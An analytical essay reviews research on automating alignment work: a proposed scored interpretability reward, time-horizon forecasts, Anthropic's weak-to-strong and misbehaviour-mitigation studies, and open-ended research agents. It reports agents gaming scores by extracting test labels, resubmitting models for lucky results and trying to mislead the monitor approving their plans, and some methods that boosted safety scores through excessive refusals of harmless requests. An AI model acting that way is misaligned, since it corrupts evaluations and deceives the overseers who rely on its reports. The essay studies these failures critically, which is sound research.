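The agents that studied circuits used methods people had already invented, such as activation patching. *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a 2025 post, describes how agents might invent new methods themselves and receive a score that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of an explanation.

In this post, interpretability means any method that examines a model's internals and outperforms methods that use only its inputs and outputs. The new methods might look nothing like features or circuits. The author assumes that AI systems already match research scientists at a leading laboratory on well-specified tasks that take a person a month. Since that assumption covers most of the necessary ability, the argument is mainly about whether such systems' progress in interpretability could be checked automatically.

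### How the score works

Haklay and colleagues graded explanations against published ones, some of which were doubtful. The proposal avoids this problem by grading an interpretability method on whether it helps an agent with tasks about the model. A research agent writes the method, *I*, as code. The code processes a model, *M*, once and stores the result, much as researchers train a sparse autoencoder once and then reuse its features. An execution agent then attempts a set of tasks about *M*, with and without the stored result. The research agent earns a reward if the stored result makes the execution agent more accurate or saves it computation. Training adjusts the research agent to earn more reward, and the program keeps the best method so far.

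The research agent practises on some tasks but is rewarded for results on other tasks that it never sees. The author compares this to science, where a theory based on one kind of observation has to predict another. A classifier that detects a single property in the model's activations should therefore do badly, unless that property is useful across many tasks, as the model's confidence might be. The reward depends on how much a method improves the execution agent's performance, because that agent could probably solve the tasks without any method if it had enough computation.

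The author writes the reward as:

R = E_{t~T} [ R_t ( E_{x~t} [ I(x, t, v_{I,M}) ] ) ]

Here v_{I,M} is the stored result of running the method *I* on the model *M*. The variable *t* is a task, *x* is a question from that task, and I(x, t, v_{I,M}) is the method's answer to *x* using the stored result. The inner E averages over the questions in a task, and the outer E averages over tasks drawn from the collection *T*. R_t converts performance on one task into a reward, and R is the average reward over the tasks. The formula leaves out the comparison with unaided work and the penalty for computation, but the post's pseudo-code includes both in R_t. The penalty does not count the first pass over the model.

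One of the proposed tasks is to predict which of several training examples would improve a model most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each question offers ten examples. Without help, the execution agent picks the best one 50% of the time and uses 20 units of computation. With method A, it is right 65% of the time and uses 8 units. If the reward is the gain in accuracy plus 0.01 for each unit saved, then:

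R_t = (0.65 − 0.50) + 0.01 × (20 − 8) = 0.27

If method A earns 0.08 and −0.05 on two other held-out tasks, its overall reward is the average of the three, 0.10.

Which method wins can depend on how much reward each saved unit of computation earns. If method B were right only 55% of the time but used 4 units, it would earn 0.21 on the first task and lose to method A. If each unit saved were worth 0.03 instead, method B would win by 0.53 to 0.51. The author concedes that the reward may only work with a precisely tuned formula for penalizing computation, and that finding it by trial and error could be too expensive, in which case the project would need a theoretical advance. The post also mentions a theory-first approach from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants to score explanations by how compactly they account for a model's behaviour. The author thinks the task-based route is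 more likely to succeed because it probably doesn't need a breakthrough.

### Which tasks could provide the reward

In a suitable task, the answer takes a lot of compute to predict from behaviour alone, predictions take little compute to check, and interpretability could in principle help. Choosing the best training example takes a lot of compute because the direct method is to train a copy of the model on each candidate and compare the results. Researchers can do this once to get the right answers, then use them to check every later method with little compute.

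Nobody knows in advance whether interpretability will help with a particular task, but the author doesn't think this is a serious problem. Tasks where it can't help only slow down training, and researchers can drop any that turn out to be hard to validate. The author guesses that about 25 tasks would be enough. Other candidate tasks include estimating how well a model could perform with the best possible prompt, and predicting how well a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) will work on new requests.

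Twenty-five tasks may be too few. The pseudo-code uses rewards from the held-out tasks to update the research agent, so over many rounds the agent could adapt to those tasks without seeing them. The author also plans a third set of tasks, which could serve as a final test, but splitting the 25 tasks evenly would leave only about eight in each set.

Someone also has to design the tasks, and current models may not be much help. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recently asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The result suggests that people would have to design the tasks for now, although METR's evaluations were not interpretability tasks.

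The author also rules out any task that needs a language model as a judge, because with enough training the research agent would learn the judge's biases instead of how the network works. This excludes some tasks that matter a lot for safety, such as finding the situations in which a model would behave badly, which requires a judge to recognise bad behaviour. Researchers could still use a finished method to search for such situations, but the author isn't sure how much they could optimise the search before it started to exploit the judge.

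### The fixed execution agent

A commenter on the post pointed out that the execution agent never changes, even though it has to use whatever the research agent invents. For example, a sparse autoencoder doesn't detect unusual inputs by itself, so someone has to work out how to use it for that. In the formula, the method both represents the model and answers the questions, but in the pseudo-code only the agent that produces the representation improves.

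The author agreed that keeping the execution agent fixed matters, and said that giving it no access to the model was an oversight. Limited access might help by letting the agent run some of its own queries. But the author also sees a benefit in keeping the agent fixed, because the stored result then has to be in a form that an agent can use without special training.

I think the objection is valid, because an excellent method could earn a low reward if the execution agent can't use it properly. Researchers could train the execution agent as well, but for a fair comparison they would also have to train a copy that works without the method.

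The commenter also questioned whether the result would count as interpretability, since the reward doesn't require the stored result to be understandable to a person. The author accepted that it might not be an interpretability method in the current sense. Such a method could still be useful for safety, but people would find it harder to learn from.

### What a successful method might look like

The author gives probabilities for five outcomes, on the assumption that the training works and produces methods far better than those people have developed.

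| Outcome | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| A full translation of the network into concepts people use | 5% |
| New structures, more general than features and circuits, that account for much of the model's performance | 35% |
| A collection of tools for particular tasks, with no systematic insight | 25% |
| Methods that use only the model's behaviour beat interpretability on every task | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

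These are one person's guesses, but they imply that a high reward would often not lead to understanding. Only the first two outcomes, with a combined probability of 40%, clearly give people a systematic account of the network. The author thinks a suitable reward for compact explanations could prevent the third and fourth outcomes.

The author thinks a full translation would nearly solve alignment. The more likely outcome, new structures, would give researchers a description of the network that they could try to use for other purposes. The author expects this to help detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. A method that can estimate a model's best possible performance has probably found structures that determine what the model can do. Researchers could then check whether those structures behave differently when the model fails on purpose than when it fails by accident.

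The author is less hopeful about detecting a model scheming towards a long-term goal. If the goal plays out over a span ten times longer than any input used in training, it's unclear why training would have led the method to represent it. The author didn't test either prediction, but the contrast seems plausible. It suggests that success on scored interpretability tasks may not carry over to some of the most important uses of interpretability.

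### Can agents do research that has no metric?

The proposal needs a reward to be defined before training starts, so the author doesn't extend it to corrigibility or power-seeking. Anyone who could write down the right metric for such a concept would already have done much of the research.

Suppose a laboratory measures power-seeking by counting the permissions a model requests beyond what its task needs. A model that asks to read every log file while fixing a bug gets a bad score. Another model gets a perfect score because it requests no permissions, even though it persuades its manager to approve whatever it recommends. Training models to lower this count would favour the persuasive one. The count might still be useful as a warning sign, but the laboratory can't use it to check whether its definition of power-seeking is right.

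"Understanding a network" is also a vague concept, and the proposal replaces it with a measure of how much a method helps predict the network's behaviour. If this measure is slightly wrong, researchers still get a tool that makes useful predictions, but a slightly wrong definition of power-seeking could lead them to trust a dangerous model. So it's reasonable to accept a rough metric for interpretability while still being wary of one for power-seeking.

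However, the lack of a metric only shows that agents can't learn this work through the proposed training. They might still do it with skills they learned elsewhere. In the 1930s, mathematicians gave several precise definitions of what it means for a function to be computable, and became confident in them partly because the definitions turned out to be equivalent. Nobody could have used this equivalence as a score in advance, but it was good evidence afterwards. An agent might likewise propose a definition of power-seeking that people can recognise as good.

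People can also rate conceptual work without a formal metric. METR (2026) used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments as one of the five tests in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Newsroom America reports that, in newer METR results, models still do worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers can use ratings to measure progress, but training models on them would still reward approval rather than correctness.

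Another option is to judge the process that produced the research. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes this from judging the output, and notes that most real evaluation mixes the two. For example, a laboratory might take an agent's definition of power-seeking more seriously if the agent has a good record on problems with known answers. A good record in interpretability could count as evidence, but only to the extent that skill at interpretability carries over to conceptual work.

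In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) thinks current models can help more with proposing definitions than with choosing between them. A model might generate 20 ways to formalise a concern, but a person still has to judge which one captures it. He expects AI to improve this work by a factor of about two, with no larger change before late 2027. He also says the quantitative evidence is thin and asks for benchmarks. He suggests that a tool that quickly turns a formalisation into testable predictions could speed up the work.

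### Checking the forecast

The author's 66% forecast interval for open-ended interpretability research is 2027 to 2030. The author assumes that developing new paradigms requires AI systems to handle tasks that would take a human 40 to 1,000 hours, or roughly one week to six months of full-time work. The author also assumes that the length of task these systems can handle doubles every 100 to 250 days.

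The doubling times come from METR's work on time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model may be much faster. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors at METR introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

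Progress since then has been at the fast end of the author's range. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That is a little over four doublings in 14 months, or about one every 100 days, though METR changed its set of tasks during that time. METR (2026) separately estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

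Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, the author's assumptions give these dates:

| Task length | Doublings needed | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every 250 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 hours | 1.3 | September 2026 | April 2027 |
| 1,000 hours | 6.0 | December 2027 | June 2030 |

The forecast therefore looks roughly right, perhaps slightly late. Mythos Preview may already have passed the 40-hour mark. According to the commentary *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic reported that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. Three tasks are too few to establish a time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

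If developing a new paradigm took only a week of skilled work, agents should be starting to produce new paradigms about now. The circuit studies don't show anything close to this, although they mostly used older models. The upper end of the author's range seems more realistic to me, but the right number is very uncertain. The author acknowledges that it is hard to convert the time people spend on interpretability papers into a task length. For example, work that several people could have done in parallel arguably shouldn't count in full.

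Extrapolating the horizon also has problems. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that systematic errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the author's doubling rates, an error of that size would move the dates by about four to ten months.

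Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises much more steeply. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Past growth that includes the easy stretch may make the next six doublings look easier than they will be.

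A bigger concern is that METR's tasks may not resemble research. They are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people grade the work as a whole. The proposed reward would make interpretability more like METR's tasks, so the forecast depends on the reward working.

Agents do less well on real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks that take two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours at most. With a starting horizon of three hours, the author's assumptions would put automation between late 2027 and mid-2032.

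The real-world horizon is growing, though. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they did better than that on the four-to-eight-hour tasks. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task agents at OpenAI can complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

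### What the forecast leaves open

The forecast covers only interpretability, though some other areas of alignment research may suit the same approach. Anthropic, for example, has tested how well agents can reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy, using benchmarks to score their work.

Even if an AI has a longer time horizon, people may not be able to check all the work behind its results. Pfau, who works on ways to supervise advanced AI, argues that the fuzzy judgements in a long task, such as what to plot and which patterns to flag, are too numerous and spread out to check. The proposed reward would penalise judgements that make a method less useful on the held-out tasks, but not mistakes that only matter elsewhere.

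Agents also need to be more reliable for conceptual work, because it has no score. If an agent invents a good interpretability method one time in ten, a laboratory can run it a hundred times and use the reward to find the best result. An agent that writes a good definition of power-seeking one time in ten would be much less useful, because someone would have to work out which of the hundred definitions were good.

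## Agents on scored alignment problems outside interpretability

Agents may have made progress in interpretability because researchers can score parts of it, or because something about the subject suits agents. If scoring is the reason, agents should also do well on other alignment problems that can be scored. Researchers at Anthropic ran two relevant studies in 2026. In the first, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgement. In the second, they tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and sycophancy.

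### Learning from a weaker teacher

People can usually tell whether a model's answer is good, and developers use these judgements to train the model. Judging answers gets harder when the model has more knowledge than they do. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem, with a weak model in place of the human. The weak model labels some examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. Ideally the stronger model ends up better than the weak one, because it already has the relevant knowledge and only has to infer the intended task from the labels.

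Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a student with 4 billion. In the main task, a model reads two replies to a chat message and predicts which one people preferred. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on test questions. *Student* is the strong model's accuracy after it learns from the weak labels, and *ceiling* is its accuracy after it learns from correct labels. In an invented example, the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered 5 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, for a PGR of 0.25. A student that reaches 79% has a PGR of 0.95, and one that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

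Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in model use and training.

This is a big difference, but the people tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones, and the agents worked 800 hours, far more than two people can work in a week. The result shows that a laboratory can buy a lot of useful work on this problem for about $22 an hour, but not that an agent is better than a researcher hour for hour.

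One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.93, started with a tool from interpretability. Without using labels, the agent trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to find a direction in the student that seemed to separate better replies from worse ones. The agent then gave more weight to the teacher's labels where they agreed with the probe. Finally, it adjusted the student to prefer the same reply regardless of the order of the two replies, since a model that always favours the first reply is responding to position, not quality.

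Wen and colleagues found most of the methods simple and intuitive, and spent far less time understanding and verifying them than they would have needed to devise them. That supports OpenAI's old premise that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it, at least when a program has already scored the results.

Besides supplying the score, the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline. More detailed guidance hurt performance, because agents given a fixed sequence of steps could no longer try a small experiment before committing to a large one.

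Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. Leike, who co-authored the study, made a similar proposal for fuzzy tasks, but in this study the score is used to filter the ideas.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The 0.97 score was not strictly a held-out result, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, though they never saw the correct labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively let the agents consult the test set while improving their methods. An agent could train many copies of a model from different random starting points, keep whichever scored best, and build the next version on it, so part of the final score may be luck.

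The researchers got better evidence by testing two of the methods on mathematics and coding, where the task is to judge whether a solution is correct. They could tune the settings but not change the methods. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still about double the human baseline for coding. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but reduced performance in coding. This method relied heavily on the student's judgements from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

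The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account its PGR was 0.78, so the strongest method may not have been tried at this scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that their setup was at fault, since they tried only one simple way of getting the larger model's opinion. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents were working with. One failed trial isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but nobody has yet shown that this work helps with a model people actually use.

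The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They extracted the correct labels from the scoring system for the five questions they were least sure about. For each question, they submitted all their predictions twice, changing only that answer, and kept the answer that gave the higher PGR. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to be judging. They also grouped solutions by which model had written them, then worked out which groups were more often correct.

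None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the offending entries.

Wen and colleagues found that, in mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on harder questions from the same subject, so testing on such questions would not have caught all of this. For example, the most common answer to a maths problem is probably right in a new competition too. This is why the researchers recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets, and why checking a scored result can depend on someone noticing what the method is using.

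### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

Failures such as sycophancy have no single natural score, unlike weak-to-strong supervision, so researchers rely on benchmarks that each capture part of the failure. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already used an agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. Sycophancy in a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 68% to 42% on an outside benchmark. The agent generated training examples and chose how to mix them, but the basic training method was fixed.

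Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents more freedom and more failures to work on. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, chose a method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents could read each other's results. They were not allowed to train the small model on a stronger model's answers, and a monitoring model checked their code for violations.

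The score starts with the closed fraction on each benchmark:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

This is like PGR, except that the ceiling is a perfect score of 1. For example, a model that goes from 0.60 to 0.92 on an honesty benchmark has closed 0.32 of a possible 0.40, or 80% of the gap.

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap they closed on three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 40%. With no improvement on the third benchmark, the score would be zero. Chen and colleagues chose this measure so that an agent could not do well by fixing the easy benchmarks and neglecting the rest.

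The agents made progress on all ten failures. The researchers later tried a leading method on a larger model, and the last column below gives that model's size relative to the one the agents worked on.

| Failure | Behaviour | Gap closed | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | Stating something it knows is false, under pressure | 82% | 4.5× |
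| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | 40% | 2.7× |
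| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

The percentages aren't comparable between rows because each failure had its own benchmarks and most had different models. The 96% for reward hacking means that a 2-billion-parameter model came close to a perfect score on a few tests, which is far from solving reward hacking.

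### Tests the agents had not seen

For each failure, the researchers held out one benchmark whose name and contents the agents were never shown. It measured the same kind of behaviour in a different setting. For example, the agents worked on prompt injection in ordinary text tasks, while the held-out benchmark had the model use tools. The highest-scoring method beat the original model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The improvements also appeared on the larger models, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

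Chen and colleagues then used Petri, an open-source tool that runs automated audits like the one Leike described. A judge model rates the worst behaviour in each conversation on a scale from 1 to 10. Petri was a cleaner test than the held-out benchmarks, because they had used those benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to test. The agents' methods did better than the original model for almost every failure and conversation length.

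The size of the improvement varied a lot. For prompt injection, the winning method lowered the Petri rating from 8.7 to 2.1 in three-turn conversations. For deception, the winning method lowered the rating only from 7.5 to about 5.7, even though it had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did just as well in the audit. Four methods per failure are too few to establish a pattern, but for deception, much of the agents' later progress on the score didn't seem to make the model more honest in new situations.

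The number of benchmarks mattered much more. In one experiment, the researchers scored a team of agents on a single prompt injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed 2% on a second prompt injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third. The researchers then gave three teams one jailbreak benchmark each. All three improved on their own benchmark, but each team's best method produced an average change close to zero on the jailbreak tests the team had not seen.

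So an agent can succeed at its assigned task without making the model any safer, even on another test of the same failure. In the main study, the agents' success depended on people having assembled several benchmarks that differed in the right ways. How well a result generalises depends partly on which benchmark the agent optimises for, and Chen and colleagues found this hard to predict. Choosing the benchmarks, which people did, is therefore one of the less well-defined parts of the work.

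Some methods that improved the scores also made the models less useful. The simplest way to make a model look safe is to make it refuse more, and in the single-benchmark jailbreak runs, some of the agents' models complied with only 6% of harmless requests. The researchers rejected those methods. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but this check could miss moderate damage. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, and by about 10 to 12 percentage points for five of them, though drops of that size were within the margin of error because the test had only 200 questions.

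### Trying it on a Claude model

The small models in the main study are very different from the ones laboratories worry about most. In a further experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 by one general index. The early version had been through some of its alignment training, but not most of it. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method, and its score came from a Petri audit of all ten failures together.

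In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure.

That figure overstates the result, because the agent was working towards this particular audit, whereas Anthropic's training also has to address problems the audit does not cover. The experiment does suggest that agents can make progress on a model of this size, which the weak-to-strong trial on Sonnet 4 had failed to show. Anthropic has not tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

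### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

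The researchers had only one attempt, whereas an agent that chose a bad setting would find out within the hour and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. Some of these ideas may have needed only a small correction, since a method scores zero if even one benchmark doesn't improve.

The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 methods all truly closed 50% of the gap and the measurements were typically off by five points, the best one would appear to close about 63%. The held-out tests help with this, because a method that scores well by luck on one set of benchmarks is unlikely to do so on another, but they don't make the comparison with people fair.

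For deception, the size of the agents' advantage depends heavily on the comparison. Anthropic reports that the best method from each agent run closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while proposals from six researchers closed 20% on average. When it compares the best agent method with the best human proposal, Anthropic puts the agents' advantage at 20%.

Those two best methods were also quite similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer when a user pressed it as it gave without pressure. For example, a model that answers "Canberra" when asked neutrally for the capital of Australia should still give that answer when a user offers a tip for a different one. The agent's version added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. This taught the model to correct false statements without also contradicting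 true ones.

The agents' ideas were generally not very original. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. AI judges rated human ideas for the same failure as no more novel. When the researchers required agents to propose more surprising methods, the winning method did much better in the Petri audit for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. Originality may not matter much for failures like these, where the literature already contains good ideas.

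Chen and colleagues then tested whether people could help by setting the direction. In 30 runs the agents started from a human idea, and in another 30 they chose their own. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, because their methods soon became similar again. In the weak-to-strong study, though, different starting points had helped a lot. One possible reason for the difference is that these ten failures have better-known fixes, which any agent will find by reading the literature, and both groups had read it.

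The result is about methods, since people had already chosen the failures and benchmarks for every run. It suggests that agents may not need an expert to tell them where to begin once a problem has a good metric.

### Cheating and a change of title

The second study made cheating harder. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could not recover labels one at a time, and they had no access to the test questions. After each run, Claude Opus 4.8 checked the agents' records, including their reasoning, for signs of cheating. It identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%).

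Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Ten had made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight had tried to mislead the monitor that approved their plans. Some did more than one of these things. Only one case reached the top three for its failure, and none became the method the researchers reported. The true number may be higher, since the monitor could only find cheating that showed in the records. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such attempts in its reasoning, but says future models may not.

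Researchers outside Anthropic have had similar trouble. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about three projects at the AI safety nonprofit Arcadia Impact, reports that models told to raise a score sometimes cheated brazenly, and that it was difficult to predict when they would. Each run also produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. The post adds that a metric often fails to capture the intent of an alignment task. An agent could then follow all the rules and still produce something of little use.

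Chen and colleagues have since changed the end of their paper's title from "Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures" to "Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures". They also added "largely" to the abstract's claim that the methods preserve general capability. The new wording fits the evidence better, because the agents' success depended on good benchmarks and the winning methods made models somewhat worse at following instructions.

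### From scored problems to unscored ones

Neither group claims to have automated alignment research as a whole. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision because the problem is "unusually well-suited to automation", and that most alignment problems are less neat. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to open-ended work, and cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning about tasks on which human judgement is flawed. They also point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are rare or new, and that others may appear only after a model has worked for days. An agent could not try hundreds of fixes for these slower failures at 30 minutes each.

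Wen and colleagues propose a way to reach unscored problems. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, laboratories could use it to train a model to judge work that is harder to score. Anthropic's example is judging how well Claude scopes a research project. People would rate some project plans, and their ratings would serve as the weak teacher's labels. The trained model might then judge plans better than the people who rated them.

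It would be hard to tell whether the method had worked on project plans. Calculating PGR requires a ceiling, which in turn requires correct labels. For chat replies, the researchers already had people's preferences to use as labels, but no such labels exist for project plans. A laboratory would have to measure the method on tasks with known answers and assume that it also works on project plans. That assumption isn't safe given the results so far, in which one method helped in mathematics but hurt in coding.

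The errors may also differ from those in the experiment, where a small model made mistakes that a larger one could often recognise. If people misjudge which projects would make AI safer, the student may share the mistake, because much of its training data was written by people. The 0.93 method gave extra weight to labels on which the teacher and the student's internals agreed. Where both were wrong in the same way, this would make the student more confident in the error.

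Both studies count against the idea that interpretability is special as a subject. Agents made progress on training from weak labels, honesty and privacy, and in several cases they borrowed techniques from interpretability to do it. So success in interpretability looks representative of success on scored alignment problems. But a sceptic who thinks early automation succeeds where work can be scored would have predicted the same results. To separate the two views, researchers would have to give agents alignment problems without a score.

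## Agents given open-ended research questions

In Anthropic's two studies, agents tried to raise a score. Most research has no such score, and experts judge the finished work as a whole. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents under these conditions. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. Researchers who had written the papers graded the results as they would grade a conference submission.

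Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. It avoids the problem Haklay and colleagues had with published circuits, because the agents could not have memorised the answers. The graders had also spent months on the same questions. Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only those accepted.

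### Two questions about the insides of models

The first question came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their co-authors. Language models have personas, fairly stable patterns of behaviour that can affect how likely a model is to exploit a reward or take unauthorised actions. The agent had to determine whether researchers can split a persona into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights.

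The second question was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that uses the model's internals and goes off only when accuracy falls, not when the data change in harmless ways.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 through OpenClaw, open-source agent software. It had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 to spend on the model. It also had time on rented chips and full access to the web. It could start helper agents and have its drafts reviewed by three outside AI reviewing tools and by another AI agent that saw only the finished paper. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

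The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and wrote code to reproduce every result. When four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the problem to a missing directory and fixed it. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in only to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline, and ask for a more readable rewrite. Before the experiment, nine of 11 colleagues had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

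The agents also started with sensible ideas. Both reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The persona agent produced a result that one reviewer found interesting. Other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more broadly. The agent found that training a model only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

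### Why the authors rejected the papers

On NeurIPS's six-point scale, the persona paper got a 2 ("Reject") and the TabPFN paper got a 1 ("Strong Reject").

The TabPFN agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no internal signal could do better than methods that ignore the internals. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, agreed that the signals it tried don't work, but called the conclusion "a huge leap". The agent also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's outputs. Nguyen thought the alarm largely repeated earlier work. On real data, its score for telling harmful changes from harmless ones fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

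The persona agent chose five traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "verbose", and its results did not hold up when it expanded the list to ten. It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list of associated words. David Africa, the reviewer, pointed out that this may be circular. A model trained on cheerful text will probably use more cheerful words, whether or not anything deeper has changed.

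Both agents abandoned their best ideas too soon. The persona agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one after that. Both started with their most ambitious hypotheses and tested them on small or artificial datasets, where a good idea can easily fail by chance. For example, a method that is right 60% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting five or fewer out of ten cases right. With 200 cases, the chance of getting half or fewer right is below 1%.

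Both agents had the resources to run better tests, since each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. One declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected it.

The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections the human experts later made, such as the traits being hand-picked, but listed them alongside lots of minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

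Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers may already be better at judging research than agents are at doing it. If so, developers could use the reviews to train better research agents. But both papers reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

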